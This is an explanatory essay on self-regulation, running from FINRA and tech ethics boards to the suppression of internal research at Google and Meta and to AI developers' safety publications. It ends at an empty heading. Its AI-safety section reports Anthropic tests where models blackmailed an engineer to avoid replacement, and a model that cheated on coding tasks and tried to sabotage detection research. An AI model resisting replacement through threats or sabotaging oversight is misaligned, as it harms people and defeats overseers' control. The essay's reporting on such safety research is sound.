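The legal objection to FINRA is that a private company should not exercise the government's power to punish. FINRA has usually defeated such challenges by arguing that it is a private body with voluntary members. Carlton Fields' *Against All Odds Alpine Wins Important Injunction* compares this argument to saying that expulsion is like being thrown out of a country club for cheating at poker. Unlike a card player who leaves a club, however, a brokerage expelled from FINRA generally cannot carry on its business elsewhere.

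Alpine Securities, a brokerage facing expulsion from FINRA, challenged the regulator's authority in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*. In July 2023 a federal appeals court stopped the expulsion while it considered the case. In November 2024 it ruled that FINRA probably could not expel Alpine through a fast-track procedure before the SEC could review the decision. An expelled firm has to close at once, so winning an appeal months later might not help it. The court left the rest of FINRA's enforcement system in place. Judge Justin Walker would have gone further, objecting that the law requires a company like Alpine "to put itself at Finra's mercy". The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in *Alpine Securities Corporation v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority* (2025).

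Eric Smith argued that FINRA could not discipline him because he had never registered with it, but the court disagreed because he controlled a member firm. He also claimed a right to a jury trial under a 2024 Supreme Court decision on the SEC's in-house cases. He raised this claim too late for the court to decide it, but the majority said he "may well have been entitled" to a jury trial. If a later court recognises that right, FINRA might have to take some fraud cases to a jury, which would be slower and more expensive.

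FINRA's system works largely because membership is compulsory, which makes its traditional defence awkward. A chemical company could resign from Responsible Care and go on making chemicals, but a brokerage that leaves FINRA has to stop trading with the public. FINRA's better defence is that the SEC can overrule it, which makes it less independent than "self-regulation" implies and is why the arrangement counts as co-regulation. The SEC can cancel a penalty that is too harsh or, as in 1996, discipline the regulator itself for being too lenient. The Alpine ruling strengthened this control, since FINRA now has to give the SEC a chance to stop a fast-track expulsion before it takes effect.

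## Technology firms' ethics programmes and internal research since 2016

From 2016, large technology companies set up ethics programmes that had no legal backing, unlike FINRA, which can expel a broker because Congress gave it that power. Outside participants could advise the companies but not overrule them. The companies also employed scientists to study the harms their products might do, and some of these scientists produced findings that their employers did not want to publish.

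### Advice without power

Americans' opinion of technology companies began to worsen in the second half of the 2010s. Foreign agents had used Facebook to influence the 2016 presidential election, and in 2018 the public learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. Google employees protested against the company's work for the Pentagon. The companies responded with ethical principles, advisory bodies and research grants.

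Google published its AI principles in 2018, including a promise not to build AI for weapons. It wrote and interpreted the principles itself, so it could also change them, and it dropped the promise in February 2025. In March 2019 it announced an external council of eight people, who would only have been able to give advice. Thousands of employees objected to one of them, the president of a conservative think tank, and Google dissolved the council little more than a week after announcing it. The members had no power to prevent this.

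Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in September 2016 to study AI's effects on society and develop good practice. By October 2020 it had more than 100 members, over half of them non-profits or campaign groups, according to VentureBeat (2020). Their majority did not give these groups control, because no company had to follow the Partnership's recommendations. One participant complained that neither the American Civil Liberties Union nor any other non-profit had "any power in this partnership".

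Access Now, a digital rights organisation, resigned from the Partnership that month after about a year as a member. It wrote that civil society's role was shrinking and that it had not found the Partnership to have changed member companies' attitudes. It also wanted a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, but the Partnership took no position on this. The members were unlikely to agree, because they included Amazon and Microsoft, which sold facial recognition, and the ACLU, which campaigned against it. Both companies did suspend sales to American police in June 2020, but only during enormous street protests.

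The Partnership's director, Terah Lyons, replied that changing an industry takes time and that the organisation's programmes had been running for only two years. She said companies had already made some incremental changes, and cited Facebook and Microsoft's part in a contest to detect faked videos. She also gave examples from the Partnership's work on fairness and transparency but declined to name the companies involved, which made her claim hard to check. The Partnership could take a position when its members allowed it, and it opposed, for instance, the use of algorithms to assess defendants before trial.

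Later attempts to consult the public had similar limits. For *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed nine people at AI companies and three outside experts. They concluded that companies consulted the public piecemeal and gave participants no power over decisions. The sample was small, but Groves and colleagues chose some interviewees because they had shown interest in public participation, so a typical company may do even less.

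### Who pays for research on AI ethics

Companies also gave money to universities. Amazon, for example, co-sponsored a $20 million programme on fairness in AI with the US government's National Science Foundation. Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compared such funding with the tobacco industry's. They identified four aims behind tobacco's grants:

- to make the industry look socially responsible
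- to influence universities' events and decisions
- to influence which questions scientists studied
- to find sympathetic academics whom the industry could use against lawsuits and new laws.

To see how far technology companies could do the same, they listed 267 computer science professors at Berkeley, MIT, Stanford and Toronto and searched the professors' websites and CVs for grants or awards from 14 technology companies. If a CV listed funding but none from these companies, they counted the professor as unfunded.

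| Professors | Funded | Not funded | Unknown | Share funded, where known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% |
| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% |
| With at least one paper on AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% |

Including past jobs at these companies and funding for graduate study raised the share of ethics researchers with a financial link to 97% (32 of 33). Of 17 position papers on AI's social effects in *Nature* and *Science*, ten had at least one author with such a link.

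These percentages exclude researchers whose funding was unknown. Depending on how many of the 16 unknown ethics researchers had received money, the true share with direct funding could be from 39% to 71%. The reported share is the same as for AI researchers in general, so there is no sign here that companies singled out ethics. A single early-career award also counts the same as a grant that keeps a laboratory running.

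Abdalla and Abdalla's figures also measure professors' contact with industry, not its effect on their research. Barnes and Bero showed that reviewers with tobacco industry funding reached different conclusions from other reviewers, but Abdalla and Abdalla did not compare what funded and unfunded professors wrote. They say they cannot prove that technology companies intend to influence academia, since the tobacco industry's intentions came out only in litigation. They think funding distorts research whatever the intention, because scientists who need grants will drift towards questions that funders like. Google made a similar argument when it questioned a campaign group's research because Oracle, a rival of Google, had funded the group.

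Industry money has also paid for criticism of the industry. Mohamed Abdalla had interned at Google, and part of his funding came from an institute that gets about a third of its money from industry. By his own broader measure, he would count as financially linked to the companies he criticised.

Researchers who refuse a company's money may still need its data. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, promised Congress that independent academics would study social media's role in elections and that Facebook would have no control over what they published. In 2021 Facebook admitted that a dataset it had supplied to such researchers left out about half of its American users. Even if the omission was an honest mistake, the academics had depended on Facebook to supply complete data.

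### Google's review of its own scientists

Business Recorder's *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020), a Reuters investigation, describes how Google tightened its control over research papers that year. Google already checked papers for trade secrets. From about June, it also asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations staff before working on any of dozens of "sensitive topics", including bias in Google's own services.

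One paper concerned systems that recommend content on services such as Google's YouTube. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this did not mean hiding from "the real challenges". A draft had warned that such systems could promote disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation. The published version says they can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content", and the authors removed every reference to Google's products. The published sentence isn't false, because a recommendation system can do either, but readers could not know that it had replaced a warning.

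Google allowed some awkward findings to be published. Its researchers showed that language models can repeat personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. Google published the paper after authors and reviewers had exchanged more than 100 emails, but without a passage on how such leaks might break copyright or privacy law. Google published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in about a year and could decide what they left out.

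The best-known dispute began with a paper on the dangers of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Most of its authors worked at Google, including Timnit Gebru, who led the company's ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarises four risks in the draft: training the models used a great deal of energy, their training data was too large to check for racist and sexist material, work on them drew effort away from other kinds of AI, and their fluent text could easily mislead people. Google's search engine, the company's main source of income, already used a model of this kind.

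Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take its employees' names off it. She replied with conditions and offered to agree on a leaving date if Google would not meet them. Google ended her employment immediately, in December 2020. Gebru says Google fired her, while Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, said the company had accepted her resignation. Her managers told her that her departure was immediate because parts of an email she had sent to colleagues were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager", Columbia Journalism Review reported.

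Dean objected that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. He also said that the authors had given Google a day to review it. The company required two weeks (Fortune, 2020). The complaint about timing is reasonable if Google applied the rule to everyone. The complaint about missing research is weaker, because the draft cited 128 works, including some on reducing costs and measuring bias, and the conference's reviewers could have asked for more. Another Google researcher, Nicolas Le Roux, said the company had checked his papers for sensitive material but "never for the quality of the literature review".

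More than 1,400 Google employees signed a protest letter. In February 2021 Google ended an internal inquiry into Gebru's departure with a plan to make its approval process clearer. It also dismissed Mitchell, saying she had broken its rules on handling confidential files. Reuters' *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt* reports that executives later told staff they were working to regain trust. The paper appeared in March 2021, and the dispute had brought it far more readers.

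### What Facebook's researchers found

Gebru could appeal to other scientists because she had meant to publish her research. Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) did much of its research for internal use only, so outsiders could not know what findings it held.

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, gave thousands of pages of the company's internal documents to the *Wall Street Journal*, Congress and the SEC. A 2019 slide about Instagram, which Facebook owns, said "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues. It added that for 11 other problems, such as loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls affected said Instagram helped than said it hurt. These corrections are fair, and such surveys measure only what people believe Instagram does to them. But Facebook had not published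 the slides, so nobody outside the company could weigh the good results against the bad.

Project Mercury, a 2020 study by Facebook's scientists and the survey firm Nielsen, could have provided better evidence because it tested what happened when people deactivated their accounts. Those who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to court filings described in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). In the filings, American school districts suing Meta allege that the company then shut the research down. One employee insisted that the study did show "causal impact on social comparison". Another asked whether Meta risked looking like the cigarette makers that had hidden evidence of harm, Firstpost reported.

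Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said that the Mercury study was a pilot and that Meta stopped it because the method had failed. Participants knew they had left Facebook, and people who have heard that Facebook is bad for them may report feeling better because they expect to. Legal Reader quotes Stone as saying that the researchers had designed the study to overcome this effect, but that the pilot showed they had not succeeded.

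The objection about expectations is scientifically sound, since people know when they have given up Facebook. It would explain why Meta did not continue with that design, but not why it withheld the result, which it could have published with a warning about the pilot's weakness. Economists at Stanford and New York University ran a similar but larger experiment in 2018. They paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks, found a small improvement in well-being, and published the result in 2020. Meta could also have tried other methods, such as testing changes to its apps on users who don't know about the test. It often runs such tests, and they largely avoid the problem of expectations.

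The filings also allege that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. That answer may have been sincere if Meta distrusted Mercury, but members of Congress might have drawn a different conclusion from the data.

In September 2025 former Meta researchers told a Senate subcommittee that the company's lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes vetoed research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since 2022. As with Google's 200 papers, the total does not show which studies, if any, the company blocked.

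### The research in court

In March 2026 juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles found against Meta on successive days. The Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). Meta has appealed the Los Angeles verdict. In August the New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million, mostly for treatment services for young people, according to the Associated Press' *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026).

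Internal documents were central to a larger trial that opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August. Lawyers for 29 states accused Meta of concealing research that showed Instagram was addictive to teenagers. One document called young users "the best ones" and another described teenagers as "hooked", according to The Irish Times' *US states accuse Meta of hiding research on teen social media addiction* (2026). Meta defended its safety practices as the best in the industry. In a separate trial in Tennessee, one of its safety executives said she could not rule out addiction but had seen evidence only of "problematic use".

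Many scientists doubt that "addiction" is the right word, and Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that the March verdicts rest on a mistake about the science. This dispute matters less to the accusation of concealment, because a company can mislead the public about what its researchers found even if later studies prove the researchers wrong.

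In the states' case, no court decided whether Meta had done so, because the company settled eight days after the trial opened. Without admitting wrongdoing, it agreed to pay about $17 billion over ten years and change its apps for minors. The settlement covered claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). In the tobacco case, by contrast, Judge Kessler heard nine months of evidence and published her findings. Meta's documents have mostly reached the public through its opponents, who naturally choose the most damaging ones.

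More internal Meta documents came out in October 2026. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reports that Meta set a goal to "get the academic community to disavow" Jonathan Haidt, a professor who links social media to the decline in young people's mental health. The same documents describe Meta rebuffing employees who wanted to study its effects on teenagers. A company confident in its products could have run those studies and used the results to answer Haidt. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that later that month Meta settled with a teenager in the middle of another trial.

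### The incentive not to know

Meta's opponents could quote the company's own research against it. A company that never studies whether its product harms children has no such research to hand over, even if its product is just as harmful. Lawsuits over concealment can therefore discourage companies from doing research that would reveal harm.

Suppose a company is deciding whether to study a suspected harm. Let q be the chance that the study finds it, F what the company would gain by finding the problem early enough to fix it, and K the cost of the study. Let r be the chance that the findings reach a court, and D the extra damages the company would then pay because it knew. The study is worth doing, for the company, if

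q × F > K + q × r × D

With invented numbers, let q be 40%, F $50 million, K $1 million, r 50% and D $200 million. The expected gain is $20 million and the expected cost is $41 million, so the company is better off not looking. Harm to users enters the calculation only through F and D.

The law weakens this incentive but doesn't remove it. A company can be liable for dangers it should have known about, but proof that it did know tends to make a jury angrier and can justify punitive damages. If courts treated a failure to investigate an obvious danger almost as severely as concealment, D would be smaller. If D were $40 million, the expected cost in the example would fall to $9 million and the study would be worthwhile.

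Lawmakers could instead protect internal research from use in court. American courts already give similar protection to safety improvements made after an accident, which an injured person generally cannot use to prove that the company was at fault. Most courts do not extend this protection to internal investigations. Extending it would encourage companies to look for harm, but people whom a company had knowingly hurt would lose some of their best evidence.

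Companies can also run sensitive studies through their lawyers, as tobacco companies did, hoping to keep them secret under attorney-client privilege, which keeps communications made for legal advice out of court. The judge who approved the states' settlement raised concerns about how Meta was handling privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

A better remedy is to stop leaving companies to decide whether the research is done. Drug makers must test their products before selling them, so a careless company can't avoid producing the evidence that a careful one would. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms, whether or not the platforms would have studied the question themselves.

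The states' settlement with Meta sets up a foundation to study teenagers' well-being online and appoints an independent auditor to check that Meta keeps its promises, as Scientific American reported. How much the foundation learns will depend on the data it can get and on who chooses its questions. The auditor's reports go to the states, which apparently have to keep them confidential. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Tech Policy Press that the public is therefore unlikely to see the data.

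## Safety research published by AI developers

Outsiders learned most of what they know about Meta's research on teenagers from leaks and lawsuits. The companies that build the most capable AI models are more open about risk. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI regularly publish papers on how AI might deceive its users, help criminals or escape human control, and some of the results embarrass them. But each company chooses which risks to study and which results to release. Several researchers have counted the papers to see whether those choices follow the companies' interests.

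### What three companies studied

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found 80 papers by these three companies, dated January 2022 to July 2024, on preventing large-scale accidents or misuse. They put each paper in the category that fitted it best.

| Research area | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback: training models on people's judgements of their answers | 31 | 39% |
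| Interpretability: working out what happens inside a model | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness: keeping a model reliable under attack or in unusual situations | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations: testing for dangerous abilities and tendencies | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking, honesty, unlearning dangerous knowledge, and safety by design | 10 | 13% |
| Deliberately building misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, in order to study them | 1 | 1% |
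| Risks from interactions between AI systems | 0 | 0% |
| Control: limiting the harm a misaligned model could do | 0 | 0% |

Delaney and colleagues then considered three incentives a company might have to do each kind of research: a better reputation, easier dealings with regulators, and a more useful product.

In the standard technique for training on human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the company trains the model to give the kind they prefer. This protects the company's reputation because the chatbot insults fewer users. It helps with regulation because the chatbot is less likely to produce hate speech or advice on committing crimes, which a law may forbid. The largest benefit is that the model becomes more useful. After its initial training, a model only continues a piece of text, whereas one trained on human feedback responds to the user's request. All three incentives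 favour this research, and the companies published more of it than of anything else.

Companies have much less to gain from research that deliberately builds misaligned models. The headlines may frighten customers, and the findings may strengthen the case for new laws. If an accident follows, a company that knew of the danger may look negligent in court. The experiments often use simple models, so they are little help in building better products. The three companies published one such paper in two and a half years.

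The incentives match the paper counts well, but this is less impressive because Delaney and colleagues assessed the incentives after counting the papers. Interpretability is also a poor match, since it made up nearly a quarter of the papers even though few customers notice it and its commercial benefits are indirect. Delaney and colleagues suggest that it may help with hiring, or that it reflects the values of Anthropic, which wrote most of the interpretability papers. They left company values out of their analysis because they couldn't tell which topics those values would favour.

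Safety evaluations matter most for self-regulation, because a company that designs the test can influence what counts as passing. Delaney and colleagues note that this could be harmless, since developers know technical details that outsiders don't. But a company could design a test that looks rigorous and is easy to pass. Paying an outside firm to write the test only partly solves the problem, because the firm may expect more work if its tests are lenient. Delaney and colleagues therefore wanted governments and charities to fund evaluations too, however much companies were spending.

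### How their forecast has held up

Delaney and colleagues expected three areas to stay neglected: deliberately misaligned models, interactions between AI systems, and safety by design, which means replacing today's methods with ones that are safer from the start. They expected somewhat more work on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning.

AI developers have published studies of models that they deliberately misaligned. In March 2025 Anthropic reported that it had trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it, and three of them succeeded. In June OpenAI described training models to give bad advice in one narrow area, such as car maintenance, and studying why they then misbehaved in others. In November Anthropic found that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also tried to sabotage research meant to detect such cheating.

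Delaney and colleagues had allowed that Anthropic might continue this kind of research against its incentives, because its researchers had pioneered it. OpenAI's interest is harder to reconcile with their forecast. One explanation is that the research became more useful commercially, since companies now sell models that write software for hours without supervision, and a model that cheats is a worse product. But this explanation fits the theory of incentives only if the estimate of one incentive is changed after the event, and with such changes the theory could explain almost any pattern of publication.

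The forecast was more accurate on control. Delaney and colleagues thought companies would adopt it if outside researchers' work showed promise, and by 2025 companies had done so. Google DeepMind's safety plan of April 2025 included monitoring as a second line of defence in case a model was misaligned. Google DeepMind also published some mostly theoretical papers on interactions between AI systems in late 2025. Safety by design seems to have remained rare at the companies. The largest commitment to it that Delaney and colleagues mention is the British government's £59 million for one version.

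These examples show only that some categories are no longer empty. Finding out whether the shares have changed would require a new count.

### Risks in products people already use

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers research on products already in use, which Delaney and colleagues left out. It draws on 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, of which 1,178 dealt with safety and reliability. The papers came from five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities.

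Credit for papers with authors from several institutions was divided among those institutions. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got half a paper and half the citations. By this count, the companies had written 1,527 papers and the universities 3,578, but the companies' papers had about 120,000 citations and the universities' papers 79,000. In safety and reliability, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each had far more citations than any of the six universities. A few companies therefore have a great deal of influence over what other researchers read and build on.

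Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for words related to eight risky uses or problems. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows how many papers the companies would have written if they had covered each topic at the same rate as the universities.

| Topic | University papers | Company papers | Company papers at the universities' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 23 |
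| Medical settings | 53 | 9 | 23 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 15 |
| Persuasion, flattery, addiction and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 | 7 |
| Factual and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 12 |
| All eight topics | 217 | 67 | 93 |

The companies neglected research on misinformation and medicine but did twice as much on errors as one would expect, as the usefulness incentive predicts. Customers notice when a chatbot invents a fact and may switch to a competitor, whereas if someone uses the chatbot to spread falsehoods, most of the harm falls on strangers.

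Strauss and colleagues emphasise that only 4% of company papers dealt with any of the eight topics, but that is a share of all the companies' papers on generative AI, most of which have nothing to do with safety. The figure for universities was only 6%, so commercial motives can't be the whole explanation. Strauss and colleagues also blame a preoccupation with existential risk, which directs attention to what a future model might do on its own. Their keyword search is crude. It counted a paper as medical if it mentioned hospitals, clinicians or health insurance, and would have missed one that mentioned only patients.

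Strauss and colleagues found no papers on behaviour that covered addiction or emotional attachment to chatbots, although families had already sued the chatbot company Character.AI over this. University researchers couldn't easily do this research themselves because the companies hold the records of how people use their products. Strauss and colleagues propose giving academics limited samples of these records and giving accredited auditors fuller access under confidentiality agreements. Regulators could demand whatever records they needed. In return, companies would get some legal protection, since the records might otherwise help people sue them.

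Companies have since published some research of this kind. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's about 800 million weekly users, or over a million people, had conversations in a given week that showed signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI released the figure two months after the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued the company. The disclosure was useful, but nobody outside OpenAI could check the figure or work out whether ChatGPT made such users better or worse.

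### Testing for safetywashing

Counting papers by topic also assumes that work labelled as safety research makes models safer, but some of it mainly makes them more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made this suspicion measurable in *Safetywashing*. They use the title word to mean presenting general improvements in AI as progress on safety, whether or not anyone intends to mislead.

The researchers tested benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks that developers use to score models. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then combined each model's results into a single capabilities score, weighting the benchmarks so that this score varied as much as possible between models. It accounted for 71% of the variation in the models' results.

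They then ranked the models by capabilities score and by their score on a safety benchmark, and compared the rankings. If no models tie, the correlation between the rankings is

r = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose that five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on ability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. Four of them differ by one place, so Σd² is 4 and r is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. Anyone who knew how capable these models were could have guessed most of the safety ranking. If the safety ranks were 4, 2, 5, 1, 3 instead, Σd² would be 26 and r would be −30%, so the benchmark would be measuring something else.

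| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions about people | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −50% |
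| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −67% |

Benchmarks of general ability had an average correlation of about 68% with one another, so the top three safety benchmarks are hard to distinguish from ability tests. A company that trained a larger model could expect higher scores on all three without doing any safety research. More capable models did worse on sycophancy, so a developer that improves its sycophancy score has probably worked on the problem deliberately.

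The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of topic. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Ren and colleagues measured calibration in two common ways. One measure had a 96% correlation with accuracy and the other 20%, so a company could choose the first and present a gain in accuracy as a gain in calibration.

Ren and colleagues work mostly at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. One of them, Dan Hendrycks, helped to create ETHICS, which makes their criticism of it more credible. They also found that Google DeepMind had misused a benchmark by reporting results on a set of questions about social bias that the benchmark's creators had included only as a comparison. Scores on that set had a 77% correlation with general ability.

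A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with models' general ability. If more capable models repeat fewer misconceptions, their users benefit, though the developer deserves no extra credit for safety. The correlation could also come partly from safety work, because the companies with the most capable models tend to have the largest safety teams. A low correlation shows only that a benchmark measures something other than ability, which might not be safety.

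The test is relevant to the 2024 count because research on human feedback, the largest category at 39%, aims to produce the kind of answers that score well on MT-Bench. A company with no interest in safety would probably have done some of that research.

Later work suggests that correlation with ability is only one of several faults in these benchmarks. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found technical and conceptual weaknesses. They recommend borrowing practices from older fields of risk management, such as estimating the probability of harm and stating what a benchmark can't measure.

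### When a company says its own model is dangerous

Some of the best-known safety research published by AI companies makes their products look less safe, unlike safetywashing, which makes a product look safer than it is. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a long report on its tests. In one test, the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails revealing that the company planned to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In 84% of runs, the model tried to blackmail the engineer. Anthropic had set up the scenario so that the model could only blackmail him or accept its replacement.

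In June Anthropic published similar experiments on 16 models from several developers. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail 96% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so 80% of the time. Anthropic said it knew of no such behaviour in real use and released its code so that others could repeat the tests.

The press coverage was often hostile to Claude, as Delaney and colleagues had predicted for this sort of research. But it also spread the idea that Anthropic's model was clever enough to scheme and that the company was honest about it. The June paper damaged Anthropic less than the May report because it showed that rivals' models behaved the same way, which the public also needed to know.

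On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software that it would give access only to selected organisations. Under Project Glasswing, these organisations would use the model to secure their own systems, with up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted a sceptic who thought it "smells overhyped", partly because outsiders couldn't evaluate the model themselves. Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, was undecided, although he had earlier made an alarming video about Mythos.

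Two outside assessments give a better idea of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, got access to the model and ran its own tests. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model "a step up" from earlier ones and reported significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published in June 2026, reviewed all the public evidence its researchers could find and separated two claims that Anthropic had made together.

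The first was that Mythos Preview was much better at exploiting known flaws. Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into an index and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal because they looked at tests of an earlier version of Mythos Preview, or at benchmarks where both scored close to the maximum.

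Anthropic also claimed that Mythos Preview was much better at finding new flaws, but the evidence for this was weaker. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record rose to 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the organisations were also spending far more on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already examined. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

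Anthropic had a real danger to report, but one of its two claims went further than the public evidence. Its motives are harder to judge. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell is excellent advertising for the company's engineers, but it also cost Anthropic sales for a time. In June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

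Critics suspect a further motive, that companies publicise danger to get rules that suit them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes AI as especially prone to regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to dominate the bodies that should oversee it, because the technology changes fast and a few rich companies know far more about it than officials do. It quotes the economist George Stigler's claim that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". A large developer gains from a new rule if

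profit gained from weaker rivals > cost of complying

Suppose, with invented numbers, that complying with a safety rule would cost each developer $50 million a year. Several small rivals can't afford it and leave the market, which brings a large developer $80 million in extra profit. The large developer is $30 million better off, so it has reason to exaggerate the danger. If the rule exempts small firms, the large developer loses $50 million and gains nothing.

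The details of a policy proposal are better evidence of a company's motives than the warnings that precede it. In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed a California law whose heaviest duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, a group that included Anthropic. The endorsement is hard to explain as an attempt to burden smaller competitors, although a company might accept a mild law in the hope of avoiding a stricter one.

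Anthropic also couldn't control what others did with its findings, and a company that wanted only publicity could have found a less risky way to get it. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank IAPS, urged policymakers to treat such models as a national security risk requiring urgent action. A lawyer for someone harmed by a later model could quote the blackmail tests to show that the company had known what its models might do.

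### Research that stays inside

Alarming papers show that a company will publish some bad news, but readers can't tell how much it withholds. Companies have good reasons to keep some research private. Delaney and colleagues point out that a paper on defending a model may help attackers get round the defence. Methods that make a model safer may also make it more capable, so publishing them helps competitors and perhaps hostile governments. Writing papers also takes time that researchers could spend on other work.

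A company can give the same reasons for withholding research that is merely embarrassing. Google tightened its review of sensitive papers in 2020, and in April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company was also reluctant to release work that made its Gemini models look worse than their rivals. Strauss and colleagues found that the five companies and six universities published less in 2024 than in 2023, with the fall especially steep at Google DeepMind. Competition, rather than a wish to hide dangers, could explain that fall.

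The clearest public dispute concerned OpenAI's research on jobs. In 2024 the company disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which had studied how prepared OpenAI and the world were for much more capable AI (Fortune, 2024). The team's economists moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. Tom Cunningham, an economic researcher, left in September 2025. In a farewell message he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, citing *WIRED*. At least one other member of the team had also left. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reports the accusation that OpenAI had become more guarded about negative findings, such as how many jobs AI might replace.

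OpenAI denied that it was avoiding the subject. *WIRED* reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company should discuss hard subjects but, because it was putting AI into the world, should also build solutions to the problems it described. OpenAI has also publicly explained its choice of topics in *The “How” and “Why”*. Kwon's position is reasonable for a company, but it could delay bad news, because a finding that AI will eliminate a certain kind of job may be ready years before anyone knows what to do about it.

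OpenAI continued to publish research on jobs. In April 2026 its economists estimated that 18% of American jobs were at relatively high risk of disappearing in the near term, but that even these were more likely to be reorganised or to grow than to be lost, according to Morningstar. The article presented the estimate as an answer to gloomier forecasts, but the United States has about 160 million workers, so a less favourable headline could have said that nearly 30 million jobs were at risk. In *The AI jobs transition framework*, OpenAI says it wants to avoid both overstating immediate disruption and understating the long-run effects.

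The 18% estimate may well be right, but Cunningham's complaint makes it harder to interpret because readers don't know whether OpenAI would have published an estimate of 40%. An economist at a university could have reached the same figure without raising that doubt.

Brundage, who led the AGI Readiness team until it closed, has suggested paying whistleblowers who expose false claims about AI safety, as the SEC does for financial fraud. The payments would help most where a company had deceived somebody, for example by showing auditors a different model from the one it was selling, and less where a manager had merely discouraged a paper.

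### When a policy paper is lobbying

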